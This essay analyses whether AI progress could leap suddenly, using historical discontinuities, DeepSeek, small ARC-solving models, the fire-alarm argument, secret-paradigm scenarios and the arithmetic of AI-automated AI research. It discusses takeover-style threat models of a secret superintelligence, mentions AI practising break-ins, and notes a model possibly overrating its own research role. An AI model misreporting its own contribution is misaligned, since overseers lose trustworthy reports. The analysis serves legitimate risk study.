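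Sempere's table is a weak sample. He made every judgment himself, mostly from encyclopedia articles, and he admits that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many. The table gives equal weight to very different entries, such as aviation, robotics, condoms and perpetual motion machines. Some of the jumps are just the invention of the technology, as with the chemical method for copying DNA. Sempere suggested that printing leapt because Europeans applied Chinese methods to a simpler alphabet, which would be an example of a hardware overhang. A reader pointed out that European printers had almost certainly developed their methods independently. Another reader doubted that the modern transistor, also listed as a big jump, had any effect on how fast the cost of computation was falling.

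AI Impacts' study provides a partial check on his judgment because it included eight of his technologies. He had marked seven of the eight as plausible big jumps, while AI Impacts, working from data, found discontinuities in three. If the same fraction of his 12 big jumps held up, about five would remain, which is again one technology in ten.

### Hanson's evidence for small steps

Hanson thinks most progress comes in small steps. In his 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, he called citations one of the best concrete measures of how much progress comes in large jumps. A few papers get many more citations than the rest, but together they receive a fairly small fraction of the total, and the pattern is about the same in every academic field. He also recalled a series of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, measured by speed or energy efficiency. The line is not perfectly smooth,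 but its biggest jumps account for little of the total rise.

Hanson admitted that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, was a lump, meaning an unusually large single advance. He thought it showed that teams don't all advance equally, but that it was consistent with the lumps in computing over the previous 70 years.

Citations are poor evidence about leaps, partly because one paper can cite another only once. If papers cite 30 others on average, a paper that every later paper in its field cited would still collect only a thirtieth of all citations, about 3 percent, even if it had made the whole field possible. Researchers also stop citing ideas that have become common knowledge, and they cannot cite secret work. Citations are also distributed similarly across fields, although physics produced the atomic bomb and most fields have produced nothing like it, so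 the distribution probably reflects how academics cite more than how discoveries work. Hanson allowed that lumpiness might vary by field in some more fundamental sense.

The locomotive series is better evidence because it measures performance. But it starts after locomotives existed, so it leaves out the change from horses to steam, and it covers only one kind of machine. Hanson's general claim gets firmer support from Grace's finding that jumps accounted for about 14 percent of progress, even in trends chosen for their jumps.

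### Before the ten largest jumps

Grace describes each of the ten events, so readers can roughly sort them by whether a small project could have afforded them and whether others had failed for a long time beforehand.

| Event | What jumped | Cheap for a small project? | Long failure beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | No | No |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | No | No |
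| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of short messages | No | Several failed attempts |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of short messages | No | Eight years without a working cable |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | No | No |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Fairly | Planes lacked the range for 16 years |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | No | No |
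| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | No | Few people had tried |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | No | No |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | Yes | Yes |

Most of these jumps needed funding from a state or a large company, so the two-sign argument doesn't apply to them. Among the expensive ones, the telegraph comes closest to a stubborn failure, but its builders were held back by broken cables and investors losing interest, not by the lack of an idea.

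Other kinds of warning preceded two of the jumps. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909, so if it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Planes got faster for 16 years before they had the necessary range of about 1,600 miles, so the first crossing reflected all those gains in speed and was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Missile speeds jumped in the same way, because a ballistic missile must fly far faster than any plane to reach another continent. Grace points out that anybody who watched rocket speeds climbing faster than plane speeds could have predicted the jump.

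#### A cheap leap in physics

A superconductor is a material that carries electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists discovered the first in 1911, at 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and the record rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year after that. By 1973 it had reached about 23 kelvin, where it stayed for 13 years. Many physicists thought the record could not go much higher, because they took the leading theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin.

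In 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller of IBM's Zurich laboratory found superconductivity at around 30 kelvin in a ceramic, a kind of material that hardly anyone had considered. The next year, a related ceramic superconducted above 90 kelvin, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. Laboratories make these materials by grinding together powders of fairly ordinary compounds and baking them.

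Of the ten cases, this one matches the two signs most clearly. The means were cheap, and researchers had failed for a long time because they lacked an idea about where to look. But the discoverers could not keep their advantage. Other laboratories began making the new materials within weeks, and by 1988 several groups had pushed the record past 120 kelvin.

#### Two brothers and a wind tunnel

Powered flight, which is on Sempere's list of big jumps, also fits the pattern. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the US War Department to build a flying machine. It fell into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again on 8 December. After the first crash, a New York Times editorial guessed that a working machine might take between one and ten million years. Wilbur and Orville Wright flew nine days after the second crash, having spent perhaps $1,000.

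The Wright brothers succeeded by working methodically. When their early gliders produced much less lift than they had calculated from published figures, they built a wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing shapes and corrected the figures. They also realised that pilots would have to learn to control a machine before it had an engine, so they flew gliders first, at first tethered like kites.

The Wrights kept their lead for a few years. They stopped flying between late 1905 and 1908 and put much of their effort into patents and lawsuits, and French and American rivals overtook them. Planes did not beat ships across the Atlantic until 1919. A small team had suddenly produced a new ability, but the measures that mattered to other people changed much more slowly.

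### The nuclear chain reaction

A chain reaction is the standard picture of a leap, because a tiny change in one number decides between nothing and an explosion. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that may split others. If each splitting causes *k* more on average, one splitting leads after *n* generations to

splittings in generation *n* = *k*ⁿ

Over a thousand generations, a reaction with a *k* of 0.99 shrinks to about 1/23,000 of its size, while one with a *k* of 1.01 grows about 21,000-fold. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, reached a *k* of about 1.0006, and its power doubled roughly every two minutes.

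The jump in weapons was even larger than the one in superconductors. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which AI Impacts counts as roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But the group found no clear improvement in destructive power per dollar.

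In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read a report of the speech and thought of the chain reaction. He patented the idea, gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and spent years looking for an element that would sustain the reaction, without success. In December 1938 he told the Admiralty that it might as well drop the patent. In the same week, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin submitted the paper that led to the discovery of fission.

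Before the discovery of fission, there was a persistent failure, but very few people were working on the problem, and the most determined of them took the failure as a reason to stop. After the discovery, the signs were different and much easier to see. By the spring of 1939, physicists in Paris and New York had measured that each fission released more than one neutron, and anyone who read the journals could work out what that might mean. The American journals then stopped publishing on fission. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the silence, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it.

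The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost around $23 billion in 2018 money, much of it for separating uranium and making plutonium. Grace observes that by the time people understood nuclear weapons were possible, it was already worth trying to build them at a huge scale. Rich countries had the necessary industry before anyone had the idea, so this was a kind of overhang, but one that only a government could use. The six years between the discovery of fission and the bomb, and the size of the plants, are evidence against the view that the physics explains all the suddenness.

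### AlexNet

A famous leap in computing came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a program now known as AlexNet in the ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs. AlexNet was a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. An answer counted as wrong if the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet got 15.3 percent wrong, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry.

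*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the original paper with a new prologue, describes a network with 60 million adjustable connections that learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which gamers could buy for about $500 each. A few features of the design were new. One change to how the units respond made training several times faster, and the researchers say they could not have experimented with networks this large without it.

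#### Whether it was a discontinuity

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* checked the result against earlier progress. The group used an error rate of 16.4 percent, the result without the extra training images that helped the winning entry to 15.3. The best programs had got 28.2 percent wrong in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 points in a year. At that speed the best program of 2012 would have got 23.4 percent wrong. AlexNet did 7 points better:

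7.0 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 3 years

Cutting errors from 50 percent to 49 is easier than cutting them from 2 percent to 1, so a straight line is probably the wrong shape for the trend. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation with two other curves and got jumps of four and six years. None of these estimates reaches the ten-year threshold. But the trend is hard to estimate from only two earlier competitions, and slightly slower improvement in 2011 would have made the jump look far larger.

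Measurements like this don't show how the result looked to people at the time. One critic of the approach argued that enough hindsight and archival work can make nearly anything look continuous, and that it matters more whether an event was sudden for the people who had to respond. AlexNet was sudden in that sense. Fei-Fei Li, who had created ImageNet, reacted with disbelief.

#### What people could have seen in 2011

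Both signs were present in computer vision, though less neatly than the argument suggests. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes the years before AlexNet. In late 2006, Nvidia released CUDA, software that lets programmers use graphics cards for any kind of calculation. Few people wanted it. Nvidia's share price fell 70 percent by the end of 2008, and CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. Computing power was getting cheap for this purpose while interest in it was falling.

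The winner of the first ImageNet competition, in 2010, was only slightly better than existing work, and the 2011 winner was barely better than the 2010 one. Fewer teams entered that year, and Li began to wonder whether her project's critics had been right.

Hardly anyone connected the two. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, most vision researchers believed that people had to design vision systems by hand, and a leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks. Hinton was an exception. In 2009 his group trained a speech recogniser on graphics cards, and he told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy them. He then asked Nvidia for a free card, and the company refused.

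Most of the ideas behind AlexNet already existed. LeCun had built similar networks in the 1990s, and banks used them to read cheques, but his 1998 network had 60,000 connections, a thousandth as many as AlexNet. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that the old method had needed far more labelled data and far more computation. Li's team supplied the data in 2009 by paying people around the world to label images over the internet, a job she had calculated would take students more than 18 years. An observer in 2008 who saw cheap chips and failing programs and concluded that an idea was missing would have been partly wrong, because the labelled photographs were missing too.

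AlexNet's makers didn't get far ahead of everyone else either. Within months Google bought their company for $44 million, and other groups adopted the method. The published paper also explained that the results could be improved by waiting for faster graphics cards and bigger datasets.

### DeepSeek

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a language model called V3 and reported that training it had cost about $5.6 million. In January 2025 it released R1, which reasons at length before answering and performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model of that kind. Investors reacted as if they had seen an affordable leap, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

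The $5.6 million covered much less than the headlines suggested. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the chip hours used in the final training run by a rental price of $2 an hour, and said in its technical report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that the company had spent more than $500 million on chips, around a hundred times the claimed cost, though DeepSeek could use those chips for many models.

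Comparing DeepSeek's final run with other companies' final runs is fairer, and the saving is still modest. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that DeepSeek came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older. He estimated that training costs usually fall about fourfold a year. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* quotes his reasoning that a model should have been three to four times cheaper by then, and that a cost eight times lower would have been normal because V3 was also about a factor of two behind the American models on the curve that relates spending to ability.

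If "a few tens of millions" means $30 million, DeepSeek's figure was about five times lower, a smaller drop than the eightfold one Amodei's trend predicts. If it means $50 million, the drop was about ninefold, slightly more than predicted. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes another passage from the same essay, which says that the price of using the best models fell tenfold between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though the newer model was better.

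Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter limits on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to downplay the result. But his argument rests mainly on arithmetic that others can redo. Even if the cost trend were half as steep, V3 would be less than a year or two early, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires.

DeepSeek showed only one of the two signs, low cost. Several American companies already had models like V3, so it did not follow a run of failed attempts. Observers also had some notice, because in May 2024 DeepSeek had released an earlier model at prices so low that it started a price war in China. The surprise was mostly that DeepSeek was the company that had reached the expected point on the curve.

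### Very small models and the ARC puzzles

The ARC puzzles are a better test of an affordable surprise. In each puzzle, a program is given a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. (ARC-AGI-3, the test with small games, is a later test in the same series.) Large language models did badly on these puzzles for years, even as the models grew.

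In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at the start-up Sapient Intelligence presented the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. In October Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal published *Less is More*, which describes a simpler version with 7 million parameters. The largest language models have hundreds of billions. Both small models are recursive, meaning that the network repeatedly takes its own draft answer as input and improves it.

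| Model | Parameters | First ARC test: own figure / checked | Second, harder ARC test: own figure / checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40% / 32% | 5% / 2% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% / 40% | 8% / 6% |

The "checked" figures come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which ran the models on puzzles it keeps hidden. On the first test, the 45 percent reported for the smaller model beat the 37 percent scored by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best language models of 2025. Training the smaller model took about three days on four H100s, or 288 chip-hours, which would cost about $700 at the rent of $2.40 an hour used earlier.

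These results do not extend far. Before the test, each model trained on the worked examples that came with the test puzzles, and on up to a thousand copies of each example with the colours swapped or the grid turned. The rules allowed this because the answers stayed hidden. But the models learned a separate label for every puzzle, so they cannot attempt a new one without more training. Jolicoeur-Martineau's design also solved 87 percent of a set of very hard Sudokus and 85 percent of a set of mazes, but she had to train a separate network for each task, and none of the models can hold a conversation or write a program.

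The foundation also tested why the first model worked. When it replaced the two-level design, supposedly inspired by the brain, with an ordinary network of similar size, the scores hardly changed. Most of the gain came from repeatedly improving the draft answer. This technique is useful and cheap, but so far it has worked on small, closed puzzles with exact answers.

AI systems had already stopped failing ARC before the small models appeared. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 76 percent on the first ARC test, at a far higher cost per puzzle than the small models. DeepSeek's models likewise came some months after expensive systems had shown the same ability. Christiano's objection to sudden leaps predicts this order, and two cases in the same industry within a year are modest evidence for it.

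### How often the signs came first

Cheap means and a long-standing failure preceded three of the sudden advances described here: powered flight, high-temperature superconductors and, with the qualification about data, AlexNet. Before the chain reaction, few people knew of the failure, and only a state could afford the means. No such failure remained before the two cheap surprises of 2024 and 2025, and neither was a leap.

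All three cheap advances met both conditions, but this is partly true by definition. If a small team achieves something that nobody else could, then others must have been failing, and at least one small team must have been able to afford the means. It is more useful to know how long the two conditions lasted. For superconductors, they lasted at least 13 years from the last record. In vision, they lasted about three years, from the release of ImageNet to AlexNet, or six counting from CUDA. For flight, they probably lasted only a few years, since sufficiently light engines were new. Three years would be enough for a government to react if it recognized the conditions.

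Nobody in these cases treated the combination as a warning. Informed people usually took the failure as proof that the thing could not be done, as the New York Times did with flight, many physicists with warm superconductors, and most vision researchers with neural networks. Hinton and the Wrights disagreed, but they were trying to make the advances themselves. If a government had asked experts in 2011 whether computer vision was about to improve suddenly, most would have said no.

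The sample is also tiny, and its cases were chosen in hindsight. People remember the failures that ended suddenly but forget the years when both conditions held and nothing happened. None of the three advances put its makers ahead of the rest of the world combined, so there is no past example of the event the signs are supposed to predict. Even if the three cases had been drawn at random, three out of three would still be compatible with the signs preceding as few as 37 percent of such advances, since at that rate all three cases would show the signs about one time in twenty.

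## Leaps that would show neither sign

In 2011 most experts took the failures of computer vision as proof that it would not improve soon. Some researchers think the period before a leap in AI could be even harder to interpret, and they describe two ways a leap could come without warning. A new method could stay obscure until the system that uses it is already very powerful. Or today's leading AI systems could speed up the research that produces their successors, until one developer is far ahead of all the others.

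### Smoke without an alarm

The best-known case against waiting for a sign is Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). It begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire in a room that soon began to fill with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. In later versions, students responded 75 percent of the time when alone and 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

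Yudkowsky thinks that nobody in the groups wanted to look panicky, so each student stayed calm and took the others' calm for reassurance. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so people can leave without embarrassment. It works even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, and Yudkowsky could not remember an alarm in his life that had meant a real fire. He expects AI to produce warning signs, but none that works like an alarm. He thinks every sign will be open to dispute until AGI is running, and anyone who acts on one will risk looking foolish.

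He also doubts that experts see large developments coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first reactor. Researchers outside the leading project should be even worse at predicting a breakthrough, because it depends on what the best-informed people know, while outsiders judge by their own sense of difficulty.

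Two famous mistakes show that a short wait can feel like a long one, but not how often it does. Some outsiders judged fission well. Flyorov, for example, guessed from the lack of fission papers in journals that the Americans were building a bomb. A survey of 352 AI researchers, which Yudkowsky also cites, is better evidence. Asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the researchers gave a 50 percent chance within 121 years. A randomly chosen group was asked nearly the same question about every task instead of every occupation, and gave a 50 percent chance within 44 years. Forecasts that change by 77 years depending on the wording probably don't come from a worked-out model of progress.

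The signs can mislead. People don't know in advance how much thinking a task requires, so the first impressive tasks AI masters will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier than it looked. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, people have at various times proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was near. AI has since managed all of them, without general agreement that AGI was near.

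The two signs of an affordable leap are ambiguous, like smoke, because people can dispute both how much computation the brain does and what counts as creative. Yudkowsky complained that nobody had done all three of the following: describe an alarm, argue convincingly how much time it would leave, and name the projects that should start only after it. The two-sign argument, at best, describes an alarm.

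Events in September 2026 support Yudkowsky's point about the lack of agreement, but much less his point about embarrassment. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged the industry to slow down, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, so worrying about AI no longer looks eccentric. But President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax", and the companies disagreed about what to do. A foundation or ministry that has decided beforehand which reading it will act on does not need everyone else to agree, so Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against plans that require many governments to act at once.

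He also doubts that people who put off preparing would start when a sign appeared. While raising money for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" were quite often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. He suggests that researchers who intend to work on AI safety later spend a couple of hours every six months writing down the best scheme they can think of, and publish it so that they feel some embarrassment if it is poor. This would cost almost nothing, and it is compatible with Hanson's view that most of the money should be spent later.

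### A method that looks useless

Byrnes expects a leap in which even early evidence would be hard to find. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that the new paradigm would go from seeming irrelevant to AGI to producing superintelligence within two years. It would seem irrelevant for so long because LLMs could already do what its early versions do.

A new kind of AI usually attracts notice by earning money or by doing something people care about better than its rivals. LLMs already write, program and answer questions, so an early brain-like system that did these things badly would have few customers. It would draw attention only when it did useful work that LLMs cannot do, and Byrnes thinks little research would remain by then. He compares the system just before that point to today's probabilistic programming, a way of writing software that reasons about uncertainty. Probabilistic programming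 beats a few benchmarks and has some commercial uses and enthusiastic supporters, but most people in AI ignore it.

The developers would have little reason to release early versions. If training is as cheap as Byrnes believes, they would not need revenue to pay for chips, and their engineers could work on obvious improvements instead of preparing a weak version for customers. He therefore expects superintelligence to appear in a world much like today's, perhaps before its makers have finished testing it. Tests could also understate what the system can do. Byrnes expects it to keep learning after training, so it might fail a test on a subject and later figure that subject out.

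All this depends on LLMs covering every early use, but Byrnes allows a large exception: an early version of the new paradigm might make money in robotics. Factories and warehouses would immediately pay for a system that quickly learned to operate any robot, even if it could not do any science. If robotics turned out to be the easier application, the new paradigm would become widely known before it became dangerous.

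Small published results would also be visible to anybody who looked, but it would be hard to pick out the right one. Byrnes says the people most likely to find the new paradigm are researchers who play with toy models and put their papers and code online for free. The 7-million-parameter model that did well on the ARC puzzles appeared this way. If, to use invented numbers, 50 unusual learning methods a year showed some promise on small tests and one of them led to the new paradigm after fifteen years, observers would have had to follow 750 methods to catch it. They could train a larger version of each to see which ones kept improving, but doing this with the right method would be the next step towards building the system they feared.

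Descriptions of the research might not help either. According to Byrnes, almost everyone he can think of who is looking for a paradigm more powerful than LLMs describes the work in terms that sound like safety, such as "robustness" or "controllability". He thinks they are sincere but mistaken, and he expects regulators to be misled like everybody else. The main reason to hope for a clearer warning is that Greenblatt expects somebody would run a weaker version on a big cluster more than a year earlier.

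The two signs would still appear if the new method were developed in obscurity. Chips would stay cheap and small projects would keep failing, possibly for a long time, since Byrnes guesses that the paradigm is 5 to 25 years away. Outsiders would not see the insight, so they could not tell when the leap would come. A government that began to prepare when it saw the two signs could have many years, but one that waited for evidence that the new method worked would have two years at most and possibly none.

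### Secrecy

A project could also hide its method on purpose. Yudkowsky puts significant probability on the scenario "There’s not much sign visible outside a Manhattan Project until Hiroshima", because it is simple and a more detailed story is less likely to be true in every part.

Hanson replies that a single project rarely manages to keep a powerful technology to itself, and the history of sudden advances mostly supports him. Rivals soon copied both the new superconductors and AlexNet, though the inventors were not trying to hide anything, because scientists get credit by publishing. The Manhattan Project did try to keep its work secret, but it had more than 100,000 workers and enormous plants to conceal, and Soviet spies obtained the design of the bomb. A team of ten people with ten H100s would find secrecy much easier, and if Byrnes is right about the timing, it would need to keep the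 secret for two years at most.

So Hanson's observation is good evidence that a lead would not last for decades, but much weaker evidence that it would not last for a few months. How much a few months matter depends on how quickly the system improves. If everyone's AI improves at a steady rate, a rival that learns the secret six months later is behind by six months of steady progress. In Byrnes's scenario, the same delay could separate an unimpressive system from superintelligence.

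Byrnes regards both outcomes as bad for safety. If the method gets out, many others can copy it quickly, and nobody has time to be careful. If it stays inside, outsiders cannot evaluate the risk or help reduce it. A careful group with a large lead could use it to test slowly, but he thinks this would gain months, not years.

### AI systems that do AI research

A leap could also come from LLMs, without a new paradigm. AI developers improve their systems by using more computing power and by finding better software, which includes the network design, the training method, the data and the tools around the model. People do most of this software research today. As AI takes over more of it, improvements in AI lead to better software, which improves AI further.

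In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Eth and Davidson (2025) treat this as an open question in their Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They suppose that AI can do all AI research and that the amount of hardware then stays fixed. The developer could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. But the easiest improvements come first, so each further one takes more research than the last. Whether progress accelerates or fades depends on which effect is stronger.

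They measure this with a quantity called *r*, the return to software research. Counting both kinds of growth in doublings over the same period,

*r* = doublings of software efficiency ÷ doublings of research effort

Software efficiency doubles when a given level of ability takes half as much computing power. If efficiency doubles three times while research effort doubles twice, *r* is 1.5. Once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the problems getting harder, and each doubling arrives sooner than the one before.

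As an invented example, suppose the first doubling takes three months and a rival with equal hardware follows the same path three months behind. The table shows what the formula gives for these figures.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time to a thousandfold gain | Leader's advantage over the rival by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35 percent longer | 13 years | 1.04-fold |
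| 1 | The same | 2.5 years | 2-fold |
| 1.5 | 21 percent shorter | 13 months | about 29-fold |
| 2 | 29 percent shorter | 10 months | about 110-fold |

At the start, the three-month lead makes the leader twice as efficient as its rival. If *r* is 1, the ratio stays at two. If *r* is 1.5, the leader is about 29 times as efficient a little over a year later, although neither has done anything the other could not do. If *r* is below 1, the rival catches up almost completely. A leap by this route therefore needs an *r* clearly above 1. The leader's improvements must also stay secret, since a rival that copied them would close the gap.

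Eth and Davidson think that *r* is probably above 1. Part of their evidence is that between 2012 and 2017 the computing power that the best image-recognition programs needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 18, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They found that software in several fields improved faster than the number of researchers grew. This comparison probably overstates *r*, because the researchers also had many more chips for experiments every year. If the extra chips produced some of the progress, research effort grew faster than the number of researchers, and *r* is lower.

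#### Two obstacles

The chips also limit experiments. With fixed hardware, a developer can run more and more AI researchers, but they all have to share the same capacity for experiments. A thousand times as many researchers with no additional experiments might produce little more than today's staff. The second obstacle is time. Training a new generation of AI can take months, and if each round of improvement requires a training run, the round can't be shorter than the run.

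Eth and Davidson think both obstacles would slow the process, but that developers might still get round them. Better software reduces the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a developer can fit more of them onto the same chips. If efficiency improves fourfold, a developer can give the next model the equivalent of twice as much training and still finish in half the time. The model would be less capable than if the developer had trained it for longer, but it would be ready sooner, and the developer could make the same trade with the model after that.

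The weak point in this argument is the assumption that small experiments can stand in for large ones. If an improvement shows its value only in a model of frontier size, researchers have to bear the cost of testing it at that size, however clever their software is. There is some evidence that this happens. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the early stage of training becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times as efficient at small scale. An AI research staff that ran only small tests might miss a good part of the progress.

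#### Why neither sign would appear

The argument for the two signs assumes that if one project can afford enough computing power, many can, so they must all be missing an idea. Both assumptions could be false when AI does the research. Only a few developers can pay for frontier systems, and the winner doesn't need a great idea, because its advantage comes from making a long series of ordinary improvements slightly earlier than the others. Eth and Davidson's analysis does not depend on a sudden jump.

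Systems that can improve AI must already be able to come up with ideas of some sort, so the lack of creative thinking that observers are watching for would end gradually and publicly before the leap. In mathematics it has largely ended already, and no leap followed. The price of a human lifetime's worth of computation would offer no guidance either, because the loop of AI improving AI doesn't depend on it. Chips for frontier systems could stay scarce and expensive throughout, partly because tens of thousands of automated AI researchers would need chips to run on.

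A leap that begins inside a company spending $10 billion a quarter on computing power is not affordable in the sense used so far, so the two-sign argument does not cover it. But it could become affordable while it is under way. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would cut the computation needed for a training run the size of Grok 4's from 5e26 to 5e23 FLOP, and 5e23 FLOP cost roughly $330,000 at 2025 prices. If the software then leaked, a great many projects could repeat the run.

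A small project might rent the best available AI to do research, which costs far less than training it. Renting speeds up the project's work but gives it little advantage, because its competitors can rent the same AI and a developer can use a stronger model internally before anyone outside can buy it.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, have tried to work out whether the loop can already sustain itself. They ask whether AI would keep getting better at an increasing rate if developers added no more people or chips. The answer is yes if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

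return to research × response of research effort to AI ability × response of AI ability to software efficiency > 1

Each number is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1 percent. The return to research is the same as *r*. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They count chips as well as people as research effort, which is one reason their figure is less favourable to an explosion than Eth and Davidson's.

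For the last number they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. Tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points, so the number is about 6.5. Nobody knows the middle number well, so they solve for it. It has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point of AI ability must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the actual figure since coding agents arrived is about 9 percent, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

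That puts the product at about 0.6. A loop of this strength still speeds up progress. If a developer adds 10 percent to its research effort, software efficiency eventually rises by 10 percent. The better AI then adds another 6 percent, then 3.6, and so on, for about 25 percent in all. But the additions shrink, so progress still depends on new people and new chips.

The result is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of how fast software improves, which range from less than threefold to tenfold a year. With the tenfold estimate, and nothing else changed, the return to research doubles to about 2.1 and each point of ability has to add only about 7 percent, less than the estimated 9 percent. The requirement would instead rise to 23 percent if research effort as a whole grew fivefold a year rather than threefold, and OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing power used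 to run its own coding AI grew a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and add that the 9 percent has been rising lately. Two of them wrote in a 2026 note for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also be real but brief. If AI can improve only some parts of the training process, the other parts soon use most of the computing power. Suppose that two steps each use half of the computing power and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The whole process becomes less than twice as efficient, and progress stalls until AI can improve the other step too.

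The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might get much better at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics, programming and tuning AI software, without getting much better at running a business or doing laboratory science. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such progress need not speed up the economy. It would also fall short of the version of Hanson's leap in which a project wins by innovating across the board. Theft would still be possible, because an AI can check whether a break-in worked and practise until it succeeds.

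### What developers report

Anthropic publishes the most detailed measure of AI's role in AI research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it leads and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, and it collaborated or led in more than 90 percent. It did not work at AL5 in any area the company measured.

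Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and had its own models do the rating. A model that overestimates its own part in the work would raise the score, but this bias could not explain all of the rise from under 1 to 26 percent in six months unless it changed during those months. A bigger problem is that the index measures how the work gets done rather than how much more gets done, so a company could let AI lead a quarter of its tasks without finishing them any sooner.

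The same report says that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. So enough chips already exist to run a very large staff of AI researchers, though that staff still needs supervision.

On speed itself, the company's claims are more modest. Its Risk Report of August 2026 says that AI makes its research significantly faster, but that it does not yet believe the work moves twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This seems hard to square with another of its figures, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. The number of lines of code that each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The two fit together if writing code is only part of the job. When coding takes half of the working time and becomes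 eight times as fast, the whole job speeds up only 1.8-fold:

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.8

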